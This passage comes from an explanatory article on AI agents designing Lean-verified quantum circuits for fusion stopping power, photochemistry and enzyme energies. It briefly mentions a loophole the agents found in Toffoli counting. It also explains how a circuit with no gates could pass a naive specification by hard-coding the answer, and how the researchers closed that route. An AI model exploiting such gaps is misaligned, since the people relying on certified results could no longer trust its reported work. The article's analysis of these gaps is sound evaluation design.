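The block with the most marked items determines how long this takes. With 1,024 marked items in 1,024 blocks, the average block holds one, but the fullest usually holds five or six. Counting down from five takes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√5 ≈ 3.2 times as long as searching a block for one item. More than a third of the blocks contain no marked items.

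The agents' strongest method avoids dividing the list. It works when k is at most m, and it keeps track of sets of m items:

1. **Prepare the sets.** The program creates an equal superposition of all sets of m different items. On a long list, almost none of them contains a marked item.
2. **Query every item in the set.** One parallel round multiplies the sign by −1 for each marked item that the program hasn't yet found. Sets with an odd number of them change sign.
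3. **Mix the sets.** The program applies a fixed operation based on the Johnson graph, a network that links two sets if they differ in one item. Like diffusion, the operation doesn't depend on which items are marked.
4. **Repeat.** Fewer than √(N/m) rounds of steps 2 and 3 move most of the amplitude to sets that contain every remaining marked item.
5. **Record the items.** A final query, with the answer qubits starting in |0⟩, shows which items in the set are marked. If any are still missing, the program tries again or finds them with a simpler search.

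If two items are marked, only sets with exactly one of them change sign, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish the complete sets, which have both, from sets with neither. The fixed operation makes the amplitudes interfere so that they build up on the complete sets.

The new method is much faster than an ordinary Grover search with the complete sets as its marked entries. For two marked items among 2⁴⁰, with m = 1,024, only about one set in 2⁶⁰ contains both, so an ordinary search would need about 840 million rounds. The new method needs fewer than 32,768 in each pass.

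The method needs a large workspace. With m = k = 1,024 and 2⁴⁰ items, the set, its answer qubits and the record of found items take 82,944 qubits, not including any ancillas for the mixing operation. The agents built that operation with quantum singular value transformation, a general technique for constructing functions of a matrix by using the matrix repeatedly. The certified cost does not include the mixing operation's gates or any of the qubits.

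### Where the 2.57× comes from

| Task and setting | Number of settings | Baseline | New programs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one, m = 1 or k = 1 | 21 | 0.818 | 0.818 | none |
| Find one, m and k at least 2 | 100 | 0.942–0.997 | 0.818 | 1.15–1.22× |
| Find all, k = 1 | 11 | 0.818 | 0.818 | none |
| Find all, m = 1 and k at least 2 | 10 | 0.879 | at most 0.818 | at least 1.07× |
| Find all, m and k at least 2 | 100 | 0.060–0.955 | 0.024–0.818 | up to 2.57× |

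The figures in the last row are very low because the scale assumes that the program finds the items one at a time. For k = 1,024, the scale is about 62.6 times the work of finding a single item, so figures of 0.060 and 0.024 would correspond to about 3.8 and 1.5 single-item searches.

Grover and Radhakrishnan determined the number of rounds only up to constant factors and, in some settings, a logarithmic factor, and their algorithm may fail a quarter of the time. Shirobokov and colleagues could not use this result directly, so they wrote an error-free version with two passes. The first counts down from a limit they chose to minimize the total resources used, and the second clears whatever is left.

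For example, when m = k = 2, the first pass searches each block as if it held one item. Half the time the two items are in different blocks, and the pass finds both. Otherwise they share a block, and the pass finds one of them with probability 0.63. Including the second pass, the expected total is about 1.63 block searches, or 0.955 of the scale.

Published methods can already do better here. Using the independent registers of Gingrich and colleagues for the first item and blocks with weak checks for the second gives about 0.87. Similarly, when m = 1, replacing early stopping with weak checks lowers the baseline from 0.879 to 0.818. The researchers allowed this kind of substitution when k = 1, but in most other settings they compared the agents' programs with methods from single papers.

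They separate the agents' ideas into two groups. "Automatic recombinations" join unchanged published methods with ordinary loops and branches. In one of these, each register runs its own weak checks, and a detection restarts only that register while the others keep their progress. In another, if a search of the blocks misses an item, the program searches again only in blocks where it has already found an item, since the missed item probably shares a block with another.

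"New coherent mechanisms" change the quantum operations themselves. They include the joined registers, the Johnson-graph method, and a method for k much larger than m. This last method repeatedly moves the amplitude of found items into storage registers so that the search can continue.

Shirobokov and colleagues credit the largest find-all gains to the Johnson-graph method. They report only the combined improvement because the ideas interact, so the method's share of the 2.57× is unknown. A better schedule for the two-pass baseline would reduce that figure without changing the costs Lean certified.

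## Fusion stopping power: a proof that uses the physics of the allowed states

Unlike the search theorems, which don't cover gates, the fusion theorem counts every T gate in the simulation of a physical system. It holds for every arrangement of the protons in the fuel. It also allows the circuit to be wrong on states that electrons can never be in, and most of the agents' saving comes from this.

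### Slowing an alpha particle

Stopping power is the energy a charged particle loses per unit distance as it travels through a material, which equals the average force slowing it. In inertial confinement fusion, a driver such as a laser compresses a capsule of hydrogen fuel until nuclei fuse and release fast alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons. The fuel heats up as it slows these particles, which helps determine whether the fuel ignites.

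On the way to ignition, the fuel becomes warm dense matter, which is too hot for the usual theory of solids and too dense for the usual theory of plasmas. *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023) explains why reliable stopping-power values are scarce in this state. Experiments produce short-lived, uneven samples. The most detailed classical calculations replace the forces between individual electrons with an average force, and researchers have no dependable way to measure the resulting error. One set of these calculations can also take hundreds of millions of processor hours.

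The proposed quantum simulation follows one alpha particle through a cube of hydrogen with a density of 1 gram per cubic centimeter. The cube holds 216 protons, plus 218 electrons to balance the charge of the protons and the alpha particle. Its sides are about 0.7 nanometers long, and it repeats in every direction, so a particle that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. The alpha particle starts at about 3% of the speed of light. In the longest run, which covers 0.24 femtoseconds, it travels about three times the cube's length.

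The model holds the protons fixed because they move much more slowly than the alpha particle in warm dense matter. Classical programs usually keep the alpha particle at constant speed, but on a quantum computer that would make the Hamiltonian change with time and require a more complicated circuit. Rubin and colleagues instead treat the alpha particle as a quantum particle that can slow down, which requires few additional computing resources.

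Each run prepares a starting state, lets it evolve for a time t and measures the alpha particle's kinetic energy. Single measurements vary, so the protocol makes 50 runs at each of ten values of t, 500 in all. The rate at which the average energy falls gives the stopping power.

### Simulating a Hamiltonian

After time t, a system that started in the state |ψ⟩ is in the state e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩. H is the sum of the kinetic energies of the electrons and the alpha particle and their electric potential energy from each other and from the fixed protons. With H in hartrees (about 27 electronvolts each) and t in atomic units of about 24 attoseconds, Ht has no units.

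H is generally not unitary, so no gate can apply it directly. The circuit uses a weighted sum of unitary operations instead:

H = α₁H₁ + α₂H₂ + …, with λ = α₁ + α₂ + …,

where each Hⱼ is unitary and each weight αⱼ is positive. A one-qubit example is H = 3Z + 4X, where Z flips the sign of |1⟩ and X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. Here λ = 7. One walk step has four parts:

1. Prepare an ancilla in √(3/7)|0⟩ + √(4/7)|1⟩.
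2. Apply Z to the data qubit where the ancilla is 0, and X where it is 1.
3. Undo the preparation of the ancilla.
4. Flip the sign of every part of the state in which the ancilla is not 0.

In the part of the state where the ancilla is 0, the data qubit has now undergone (3Z + 4X)/7, or H/λ. Two steps give 2(H/λ)² − I, and d steps give a polynomial of degree d in H/λ. A technique called quantum signal processing inserts rotations of an extra qubit between the steps, which lets the designer choose a polynomial that closely approximates e^(−iHt).

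The required degree depends on λt. For a state with energy E, let x = E/λ, which always lies between −1 and 1. The target is then e^(−iλtx), whose real part, cos(λtx), changes sign about 2λt/π times over that range. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so a larger λt requires more steps. The formula that Shirobokov and colleagues use for an error of ε is

steps = λt + (3^(2/3)/2) · (λt)^(1/3) · (log₂(1/ε))^(2/3).

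For the baseline circuit at t = 1 and ε = 10⁻², the first term is 1,744,784 and the second is about 440. The number of steps is therefore almost exactly λt, and reducing the permitted error adds very few steps.

The same H can have different values of λ. The example can also be written as 3Z + 4X = 5(0.6Z + 0.8X). The operation in brackets is unitary, so this version has λ = 5. This version takes about 29% fewer steps, but each step applies a more complicated operation. The agents made the same kind of trade in the fusion circuit, on a much larger scale.

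### What the theorem states

The circuit stores each particle's momentum as three whole numbers. An electron's numbers run from −31 to 31 and take six qubits each. The alpha particle's numbers are measured from its starting momentum, run from −127 to 127, and take eight qubits each. Storing the momenta of all 218 electrons and the alpha particle takes 3 × (218 × 6 + 8) = 3,948 qubits.

The complete circuit, with its ancillas, must carry out a unitary operation W for which

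‖W(|ψ⟩|0…0⟩) − e^(iφ)(e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩)|0…0⟩‖ ≤ 10⁻².

The specification requires this for:

- every choice of positions for the 216 protons, including positions between grid points;
- every starting momentum of the alpha particle that fits the repeating cube, up to a speed of about 4 atomic units;
- every whole number t from 1 to 10;
- every division of the electrons into spin-up and spin-down;
- every state |ψ⟩ on the grid that is antisymmetric under exchange of electrons with the same spin.

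The left side of the inequality is the distance between the circuit's output and the ideal output, including any failure to return the ancillas to |0⟩. A distance of 10⁻² means the probability of any measurement result is off by at most one percentage point. The phase φ has no effect on measurements, so the specification allows any value. The circuit may contain measurements, but its overall effect must be the same W whatever their results.

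Protons in hot fuel have no regular pattern, so a researcher would need to simulate many arrangements. Each arrangement gives a different H and a different circuit, and the proof covers them all.

The cost theorem covers all 500 runs. Every run must start with its ancillas at zero, so a circuit can't save gates by reusing a specially prepared state from an earlier run. The certified total spacetime cost, Q·T, is 229,357,900,876,653,900, or about 2.29 × 10¹⁷. Shirobokov and colleagues divide by 500 and report an average of 4.59 × 10¹⁴, because a quantum computer has to complete only one run at a time. The longest runs, at t = 10, need about 1.9 × 10¹¹ T gates each, almost twice the average of 1.06 × 10¹¹.

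### At most two electrons at a point

A state is antisymmetric if exchanging two electrons reverses the sign of its amplitude. If two electrons with the same spin are at the same grid point, exchanging them changes nothing, so the amplitude must equal its own negative, which makes it zero. This is the Pauli exclusion principle. Electrons have only two spin values, so among any three electrons at least two have the same spin, and no grid point can hold more than two electrons.

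The baseline circuit does not use this fact. Its λ must be at least the largest energy of any state the circuit can handle, including states with all 218 electrons at the same point. Interactions in electron-electron and electron-proton pairs make up 91% of the baseline's λ. There are 70,741 of these pairs, and each adds 22.53 hartrees.

In every walk step, the agents' circuit uses a Fourier transform to convert the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid, applies these interactions and converts back. The kinetic energies and the force between the alpha particle and the protons stay in momentum form. Using positions halves each pair's contribution to λ, to 11.3 hartrees, but the more complicated walk step cancels that gain. The change still helps because the circuit can now count the electrons at a point.

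Suppose the potential at a grid point is v and n electrons are there. Their energy is vn. A direct method has a separate term for each electron that might be at the point, so it adds v to λ 218 times. The agents' circuit instead uses

vn = v − v(1 − n).

The first v on the right is a constant, which only changes the phase φ. The circuit therefore needs only the term v(1 − n), and it gets 1 − n from an average of two operations. One multiplies the state by i for each electron at the point, and the other multiplies it by −i. Their average is

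(iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ)/2 = cos(πn/2).

| Electrons at the point, n | Needed: 1 − n | Applied: cos(πn/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 |

The two columns agree for n = 0, 1 and 2 and differ for every larger n. An average of unitary operations cannot have a size greater than 1, so no circuit could produce −2 or −3 in this way. Not requiring agreement for n > 2 lets the potential at each point enter λ once instead of 218 times.

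The agents proved in Lean that the two columns agree up to n = 2 and that an antisymmetric state never has more than two electrons at a point. The shortcut remains valid over hundreds of thousands of walk steps because the circuit treats electrons with the same spin alike, so an antisymmetric state stays antisymmetric.

Checking every electron against a grid point takes T gates, so the circuit uses the shortcut only where the potential is strong. It splits the potential at 1.4 hartrees, which corresponds to a separation of about 0.6 Bohr radii (0.03 nanometers), and uses the shortcut for the short-range part above that value. It adds up the remaining long-range part pair by pair, at 0.74 hartrees per pair. The 70,741 pairs total about 52,000 hartrees, compared with 1.59 million in the baseline.

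### Is the restriction fair?

The circuit gives wrong answers for some inputs. This resembles the loophole that agents found in the counting of Toffoli gates, but here the researchers deliberately excluded these inputs for a physical reason. Real electrons are always in antisymmetric states, and the starting states that Rubin and colleagues propose are antisymmetric by construction.

A small error in preparing the starting state adds only a small error to the result. If a part of the starting state of size δ is not antisymmetric, the error in the final state grows by at most 2δ, because a unitary operation cannot enlarge that part.

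The restriction limits how others can reuse the circuit. If a researcher replaced the electrons with particles that can share a point in larger numbers, the circuit would give wrong results and the theorem would not apply. The baseline circuit also does a slightly different job, since it doesn't depend on antisymmetry. This application doesn't need that extra ability, so it is reasonable to count its removal as an improvement. The photochemistry specification rules out this shortcut because it covers all states.

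Testing would also have been difficult. The method that worked for the arcsine circuit puts a single value in each register. For electrons, this gives a single list of 218 momenta, which is not an antisymmetric state. After the Fourier transform, it includes cases with three or more electrons at one point, so the test could fail even if the circuit is correct. A small version of the circuit would have the same problem.

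### Remembering the total momentum

The protons do not sit on grid points, so to apply a proton's attraction, the circuit shifts all the electrons together until the proton lines up with the grid, then shifts them back. When the electrons are in momentum form, the shift is a change of phase that depends only on their total momentum.

Earlier versions of the agents' circuit added up all 218 momenta four times in each walk step, which took about a fifth of the T gates. Forces between electrons don't change the total momentum. Only the protons and the alpha particle can change it, and both act while the electrons are in position form. The final circuit therefore keeps the total in a register between walk steps, clears that register before converting to positions and recomputes the total afterwards. This reduces the number of sums per step from four to two and cuts the T gates per step by 10%.

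The momentum register needs 42 qubits because each of its three components can be as large as 218 × 31 = 6,758, which takes 13 bits and a sign bit. The circuit has 390 ancillas: 42 for the momentum, 48 that hold a state used for phase rotations, 87 that control the walk step, and 213 that serve as shared work space, which each subroutine uses and then returns to zero. The baseline has 1,702 ancillas.

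### Where the 11.8× comes from

| | Baseline | New circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, in hartrees | 1,744,784 | about 135,600 | 12.9× lower |
| Walk steps per run | 9.60 × 10⁶ | 7.47 × 10⁵ | 12.8× fewer |
| T gates per step | 99,920 | about 141,500 | 1.42× more |
| T gates per run | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.1× fewer |
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30× fewer |
| Q·T per run | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× lower |

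The figures for each run are averages over the ten times. The new circuit splits a run into segments of one atomic unit of time, each with a polynomial of degree 135,867. The average run has 5.5 segments, or about 747,000 steps.

### How the researchers built the baseline

The baseline uses three figures from the 2024 journal version of the paper by Rubin and colleagues: the value of λ, 24,980 Toffoli gates per walk step and 5,650 qubits. By the paper's formulas, about two thirds of those Toffolis move the data of the selected particles into a work area and back. Rubin and colleagues thought this part was unlikely to improve further with their representation of the problem, but the agents changed that representation.

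Shirobokov and colleagues put the published λ into the step formula and added up the results for all 500 runs. The totals are 4.80 billion walk steps and 1.20 × 10¹⁴ Toffolis. At four T gates per Toffoli, the average is 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates per run.

Their total is far below the 1.99 × 10¹⁷ Toffolis printed in the 2023 preprint for the same runs. The preprint's step formula has an extra factor of 2, but even with that factor its own figures give only about 2.4 × 10¹⁴, so the printed total appears to be a mistake. Using it as the baseline would have inflated the reduction from 11.8× to nearly 20,000×.

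Rubin and colleagues also estimated the resources needed for a product formula, which alternates many short stretches of kinetic and potential evolution. It needs 1.40 × 10¹⁵ Toffolis and 6,170 qubits. In the preprint's table it appears to need fewer resources than the walk-step method, but after the recalculation it needs 11.7 times as many Toffolis. Comparing against the product formula would have given a reduction of about 150×. The researchers chose the strictest of these baselines, although it still uses the 2023 walk-step design.

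### What lies outside the theorem

The theorem covers the evolution from |ψ⟩ to e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩. Neither the theorem nor the certified gate count includes preparing |ψ⟩ or the final measurement, both of which Rubin and colleagues consider small. For the electrons, the number of preparation gates grows roughly with the number of electrons times the number of momentum values each can have. That product is about 55 million here, before constant and logarithmic factors. This is small compared with 10¹¹ T gates, but preparation is a larger share of the total than in the baseline because the evolution now uses about a ninth as many gates.

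The starting state is also an approximation. Warm electrons are in a random mixture of states, and preparing the exact mixture is probably too hard even for a quantum computer. The protocol instead draws starting states from a classical calculation that uses average forces. Rubin and colleagues expect 50 runs at each time to be enough to handle both this randomness and the measurement noise, but they leave a full assessment to later work. The number of runs does not affect the 11.8×, because it multiplies both totals equally.

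The model simplifies the fuel in several ways. The alpha particle begins as a cloud of charge about a sixth of a Bohr radius wide. A narrower cloud would be more realistic, but its momentum would be more spread out, and the energy measurements would vary more. Because the cube repeats, the alpha particle can meet electrons it has already disturbed, so researchers have to choose its direction carefully. Rubin and colleagues used classical calculations to choose the size of the finite grid of momenta, and a proof about the grid cannot show that it is fine enough to describe real fuel.

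The theorem also limits the error in the final state, not in the stopping power. On this grid, the alpha particle's possible kinetic energies span about 480 hartrees. In the worst case, a state error of 10⁻² could shift the average energy by nearly 5 hartrees, while Rubin and colleagues aim for a precision of about 0.1. A shift that large is unlikely, because the error would have to move part of the state from one end of the energy range to the other. Tightening the limit to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the worst case to about 0.05 hartrees. The step formula gives an increase of only about 110 walk steps for each 136,000-step segment, although other parts of the circuit would also need more precise arithmetic.

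## Photochemistry: a verified circuit whose rotation angles have not been computed

Unlike the fusion model, which holds the protons still, the photochemistry circuit treats all of a molecule's nuclei, as well as its electrons, as quantum particles, because in some chemical reactions the motion of the nuclei matters as much as that of the electrons. Lean certifies the circuit's error and its number of T gates, but nobody has yet computed the angles of its 3,326,848 rotations.

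### Why the nuclei must be quantum

Even the lightest nucleus, a proton, is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so electrons adjust almost instantly when nuclei move. Chemists usually use this fact to simplify calculations, through the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. A program holds the nuclei still, calculates the electrons' energy, and repeats this for other arrangements of the nuclei. The resulting energies form a surface, and the nuclei move over it like a ball over hilly ground.

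A single potential energy surface can describe a molecule while its electrons stay in one state. Light can excite them to a state with nearly the same energy as several others, and the motion of the nuclei can then move them between states, so one surface is no longer enough. Protons also have so little mass that they can tunnel through energy barriers. Methods that treat nuclei as classical particles handle both effects poorly, and the work needed for an exact simulation on a classical computer grows exponentially with the number of particles.

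The test molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, comes from Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues' *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026). It resembles molecules that chemists have proposed for harvesting solar energy, in which light triggers a coupled transfer of electrons and two protons. It has 47 nuclei and 187 electrons, more than four times as many particles as are involved in any of the other four reactions they studied.

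The simulation covers one femtosecond. A carbon–hydrogen bond takes about ten femtoseconds to vibrate once, so one femtosecond is a unit for comparing gate counts, not the length of a whole reaction. Simulating 100 femtoseconds would take about 100 times as many gates. The errors could also add up from 10⁻² to 1, so each femtosecond would need a stricter error limit.

### What the theorem states

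The circuit stores the position of each of the 234 particles as three 8-bit numbers, which takes 234 × 24 = 5,616 qubits. The positions form a grid in a cube 44 ångströms wide, with neighboring points 0.326 Bohr radii apart. H includes the kinetic energy of every particle and the electric interaction between every pair. The interaction stops growing once two particles are within one grid step of each other, or within √8 steps if both are nuclei.

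The circuit must apply e^(−iHt) for one femtosecond with an error of at most 10⁻², measured as in the fusion problem. Neither the certified resource count nor the baseline's includes preparing the starting state or reading out the result. Shirobokov and colleagues justify this omission by citing *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026) as evidence that the evolution takes orders of magnitude more resources than preparation.

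The theorem covers every state of the 5,616 qubits because the baseline does. These include states with all 187 electrons at one grid point, so the antisymmetry saving used in the fusion circuit isn't available here. But a user doesn't have to show that a starting state has the right symmetry.

In another respect the specification is stricter than the baseline. Pocrnic and colleagues limit the error only in the part of the output where the ancillas have returned to zero. The Lean theorem also counts the part where they have not. The two parts are at right angles, so their errors combine as in Pythagoras's theorem:

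total error² = (error with clean ancillas)² + (size of the part with unclean ancillas)².

The second term arises because the polynomial only approximates e^(−iHt). If its error is δ, its size can fall to 1 − δ, and the missing part of the state ends up with unclean ancillas. The squared size of that part is at most 1 − (1 − δ)², which is less than 2δ. The baseline allows δ = 0.01/12.95, or about 0.00077, so its total error could be as large as

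√(0.01² + 2 × 0.00077) ≈ 0.041,

about four times the limit in the Lean specification.

The baseline could meet the stricter limit with little extra computation. The unclean part has a probability of at most about 0.15%. Under the baseline's step formula, making δ thirty times smaller adds only about 200 walk steps to the original 8.9 million. The arithmetic within each step would also need to be slightly more precise. The different error definitions therefore have little effect on the resource comparison.

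### Rotations that exist but that nobody has listed

The angles of the rotations between walk steps determine which polynomial the circuit applies. Here the polynomial has degree 3,326,847, so the circuit needs 3,326,848 rotations. Running it would require the angles and, for each rotation, a sequence of Clifford and T gates that approximates it. The Lean solution proves that suitable angles and sequences exist but does not list them.

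A simple equation shows how such a proof works. At x = 0, cos x is greater than x, and at x = 1 it is smaller. Both sides change continuously, so cos x = x must have a solution between 0 and 1. Finding the value of that solution (about 0.739) takes a separate calculation.

The circuit relies on two existence proofs. The first shows that some set of angles produces the required polynomial. The second shows that, for each rotation, a finite table contains gate sequences that keep the total error within the limit, using 76 T gates per walk step. This second proof adapts a technique that randomly chooses among several approximations so that their errors partly cancel, but it uses a fixed choice.

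Lean's `Classical.choice`, one of the three permitted axioms, can turn a proof that suitable rotation angles exist into a definition of a circuit that uses them. An agent can't exploit this by defining its circuit as "the correct circuit with the fewest gates", because it must still prove an explicit gate count.

The theorem gives the number of qubits, the number of T gates and the largest possible error, which are the important figures for an engineer deciding what size of machine to build. It doesn't give a gate list that a machine could run. If someone computed the angles later, they would be rounded, and the engineer would have to show that the rounded angles also meet the error limit. If the rounding errors simply added up, each rotation would have to be accurate to better than about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

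Shirobokov and colleagues reply that a computer can find the angles in time polynomial in the degree, citing a 2019 algorithm by Jeongwan Haah. That alone doesn't make the calculation practical, because methods of this kind need a number of bits of precision roughly proportional to the degree, as *Fast Phase Factor Finding for Quantum Signal Processing* (2024) notes. Here, that could mean millions of bits for each number. According to *Infinite quantum signal processing for arbitrary Szegő functions* (2024), finding the angles was once a major bottleneck even for degrees below 50.

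Newer methods are much faster. *Mathematical and numerical analysis of quantum signal processing* (2025) describes one whose running time grows as d log² d for degree d. For this circuit, that is about 1.6 billion basic operations, ignoring a constant factor, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. Controlling rounding errors is harder. *Generalized Quantum Signal Processing and Non-Linear Fourier Transform are equivalent* (Laneve, 2025) gives a provably stable method for the variant used here.

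However, stability guarantees can fail as a polynomial's magnitude approaches 1, and a polynomial that approximates e^(−iHt) has a magnitude close to 1 everywhere. *Constrained minimax approximation for quantum signal processing* (2026) reports that fast algorithms still work on many useful problems where their stability isn't guaranteed. The angles can therefore probably be found, but someone still has to compute them at this degree and check the result.

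The researchers also reply that the baseline has the same gap. Both circuits use the construction from *Doubling Efficiency of Hamiltonian Simulation via Generalized Quantum Signal Processing* (2024), and nobody has computed the angles for the baseline's roughly 8.9 million rotations either. The missing angles therefore give the new circuit no advantage in the comparison, though they make it less complete than a circuit whose every gate is written down.

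### Three changes to the walk step

The new circuit uses about a third as many T gates per walk step, mainly because of three changes.

**Copying coordinates.** To apply the force between two particles, the baseline swaps their coordinates into fixed registers, does the calculation there and swaps them back. The new circuit copies the coordinates into ancillas and leaves the originals in place. Per walk step, making the copies takes 24,194 T gates, but erasing the copies by measurement takes only 908.

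The force calculation needs 1/r, where r is the distance between the particles. The squared distance r² is easy to compute from whole-number coordinates, but getting 1/r from it takes a square root and a division, which use many gates. The baseline avoids both by averaging over many branches of a superposition, though each branch needs a large multiplication.

The new circuit averages values from a table. It divides the range of r² into intervals and uses four stored numbers, w₀ to w₃, for each. If two particles are 8 grid steps apart in one direction and 2 in another, then r² = 64 + 4 = 68. In an illustrative table, this falls in the interval from 64 to 80, whose stored values are 0.1250, 0.1198, 0.1155 and 0.1118.

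1. The position within the interval is x = (68 − 64)/16 = 0.25.
2. The circuit compares x with three registers, each in an equal superposition of values from 0 to 1. It counts how many are smaller than x and calls the count k.
3. The weights for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 27/64, 27/64, 9/64 and 1/64, as for three independent events that each have a probability of 0.25.
4. The circuit looks up w_k. The weighted average is 0.1213, which matches 1/√68 to four decimal places.

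This average is a cubic function of x, called a Bernstein polynomial. The circuit evaluates it with comparisons and a lookup in a table of 512 numbers, without multiplying powers of x. The registers hold all their values in superposition and the walk step combines the branches, so no random sampling is needed.

**Assigning charges by logic.** A carbon nucleus attracts an electron six times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus does at the same distance, so the baseline prepares a superposition with unequal weights. The new circuit prepares one with equal weights and uses simple logic to assign six branches to each carbon nucleus, one to each hydrogen, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen. Earlier work, including *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer*, had proposed this for nuclear charges. The agents' circuit applies it to every weight in H.

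| T gates per walk step | Baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving or copying coordinates | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Computing 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 774 |
| Total | about 90,000 | 30,192 |

### The 8.22× reduction

The new total includes the 76 T gates for each rotation. The first and last walk steps need slightly more gates than the others, and there are 245 one-time gates:

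3,326,847 × (30,116 + 76) + 2 × 30,132 + 245 = 100,444,225,133 T gates.

Multiplying by 6,033 qubits gives a spacetime cost of 605,980,010,227,389, or 6.06 × 10¹⁴.

The published baseline is 6.77 × 10¹⁵, which would have made the reduction 11.2×. Shirobokov and colleagues lowered it using a result from *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* (Pocrnic and Motlagh, 2026). The polynomial comes from an infinite series whose terms become negligible soon after the term number passes λt. The older formula kept about 1.36λt terms to be safe. Pocrnic and Motlagh proved that only slightly more than λt are needed, which cuts the baseline's walk steps from 12.14 million to 8.93 million without changing the steps. Their paper does not apply the result to this molecule, so Shirobokov and colleagues applied it themselves.

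| | Baseline | New circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, in hartrees | 2.16 × 10⁵ | 8.05 × 10⁴ | 2.68× lower |
| Walk steps | 8.93 × 10⁶ | 3.33 × 10⁶ | 2.68× fewer |
| T gates per step | about 90,000 | 30,192 | 2.98× fewer |
| Logical qubits | 6,198 | 6,033 | 1.03× fewer |
| Q·T | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× lower |

The three changes to the walk step explain the drop in T gates per step. Much of the drop in λ seems to come from the larger simulated cube in the Lean specification. With the same number of grid points, a larger cube has a coarser grid, which lowers both the strongest interactions and the highest kinetic energies. Pocrnic and colleagues' formula for λ gives their published value of 2.16 × 10⁵ if the cube is 44 Bohr radii wide. It gives about 1.03 × 10⁵ for the width in the Lean specification, which is 44 ångströms (83 Bohr radii).

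Shirobokov and colleagues calculate the new circuit's λ for 44 ångströms but keep the published λ for the baseline. If the baseline design ran on the same grid as the new circuit, it would need about 4.2 million walk steps and have a spacetime cost of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵. The reduction would then be about 3.9×, and the new circuit's certified cost would not change.

The theorem guarantees an accurate simulation of the grid model, but that model may describe the molecule poorly near its nuclei. Pocrnic and colleagues write that the grid must be fine enough for particles almost never to come within one grid step of each other. A standard approximation, which treats carbon's innermost electrons like the electron in a hydrogen atom with a nuclear charge of 5.7, puts them within one grid step (0.326 Bohr radii) of the nucleus about 70% of the time. Even on the finer grid of the smaller cube, they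 would be within one step about 30% of the time. As a future improvement, Pocrnic and colleagues suggest pseudopotentials, which would replace the innermost electrons with an effective force and allow a coarser grid.

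## Enzyme energies: writing a specification that an empty circuit cannot pass

The fusion and photochemistry specifications require a circuit to produce the right quantum state, but the enzyme specification requires it to output the energy of a state. A circuit can output the right energy without calculating it, so Shirobokov and colleagues had to write a specification that a circuit couldn't pass just because its designer knew the answer.

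### Why the energies matter

Cytochrome P450 enzymes break down most human medicines. Understanding how they react with a drug helps researchers predict how quickly the body will clear it and whether the reaction will leave toxic products. The reaction happens at the enzyme's heme group, a flat ring with an iron atom at its center. The iron briefly holds an oxygen atom, and in this form, called Compound I, the heme reacts with the drug.

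Compound I has several low-energy states that differ in total electron spin. Chemists call the states with spin 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2 the doublet, quartet and sextet. How Compound I reacts depends on these states, so chemists want to know the order of their energies. Density functional theory and other approximate classical methods give different orders.

The circuit uses a model of Compound I from *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450 on today's classical computers* (2022). The model has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals, and each orbital can hold one spin-up and one spin-down electron. Each of these places has its own qubit to record whether it is full, so the model takes 116 qubits.

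### Reading an energy from a phase

An eigenstate of the Hamiltonian is a state with a single definite energy E. Phase estimation measures that energy in four stages:

1. The 116 qubits start in an eigenstate, and the circuit puts a separate 16-qubit phase register into a superposition of numbers.
2. The circuit applies tens of thousands of walk steps. In each branch, the number in the phase register determines which steps run forwards and which run backwards. Each step rotates the phase by an angle that depends on E.
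3. An inverse Fourier transform converts the pattern of phases into a whole number y, which the circuit measures.
4. An ordinary formula, the decoder, converts y into an energy.

The specification fixes the form of the decoder:

Ê(y) = E_off + s · |cos(πy/2ᵇ)|.

Here b is the number of qubits in the phase register. The agents choose b, E_off and s along with the circuit. With the baseline's energy scale, E_off is about −37.50 hartrees and s about −97.39, so y = 6,530 would give an energy of about −130.15 hartrees.

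### How a circuit with no gates could pass

If the specification required only the ground-state energy E₀, the lowest energy of the model, an agent could submit a circuit with no gates, set s to 0 and set E_off to E₀. The decoder would return the right answer whatever the measurement result, and the spacetime cost would be zero.

The agent might not even need the value of E₀. Lean accepts definitions of numbers that nobody has calculated, as it did for the photochemistry circuit's rotation angles. If the specification allowed E_off to be any real number, the agent could define it as the lowest eigenvalue of H.

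To prevent this, the researchers required one circuit and one decoder to work for every eigenstate in a window of energies. The window runs from E₀ to E_top = E₀ + Δ, where Δ is 0.1 hartree, or 100 millihartrees. For every 63-electron eigenstate, the estimates must satisfy

Σ_y p(y) · (min(Ê(y), E_top) − min(E, E_top))² ≤ ε²,

where p(y) is the probability of measuring y and ε is 1 millihartree. Inside the window, this limits the root-mean-square error to 1 millihartree, with any estimate above E_top counted as E_top. For an eigenstate above the window, the circuit only has to avoid estimates that fall below E_top by more than the same margin.

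A circuit that ignores its input gives the same spread of estimates for every eigenstate. Let x be one of these estimates, capped at E_top, and let m be the midpoint of the window. Then

(x − E₀)² + (x − E_top)² = 2(x − m)² + Δ²/2.

The right side is at least Δ²/2 for every x, so its average is too. The specification limits the average of each term on the left to ε², the first because of the ground state and the second because of the eigenstates above the window. The circuit can therefore pass only if Δ²/2 ≤ 2ε², which means Δ ≤ 2ε, or 2 millihartrees. The actual window is 50 times as wide, so the best fixed answer, the midpoint, would be wrong by 50 millihartrees at each end.

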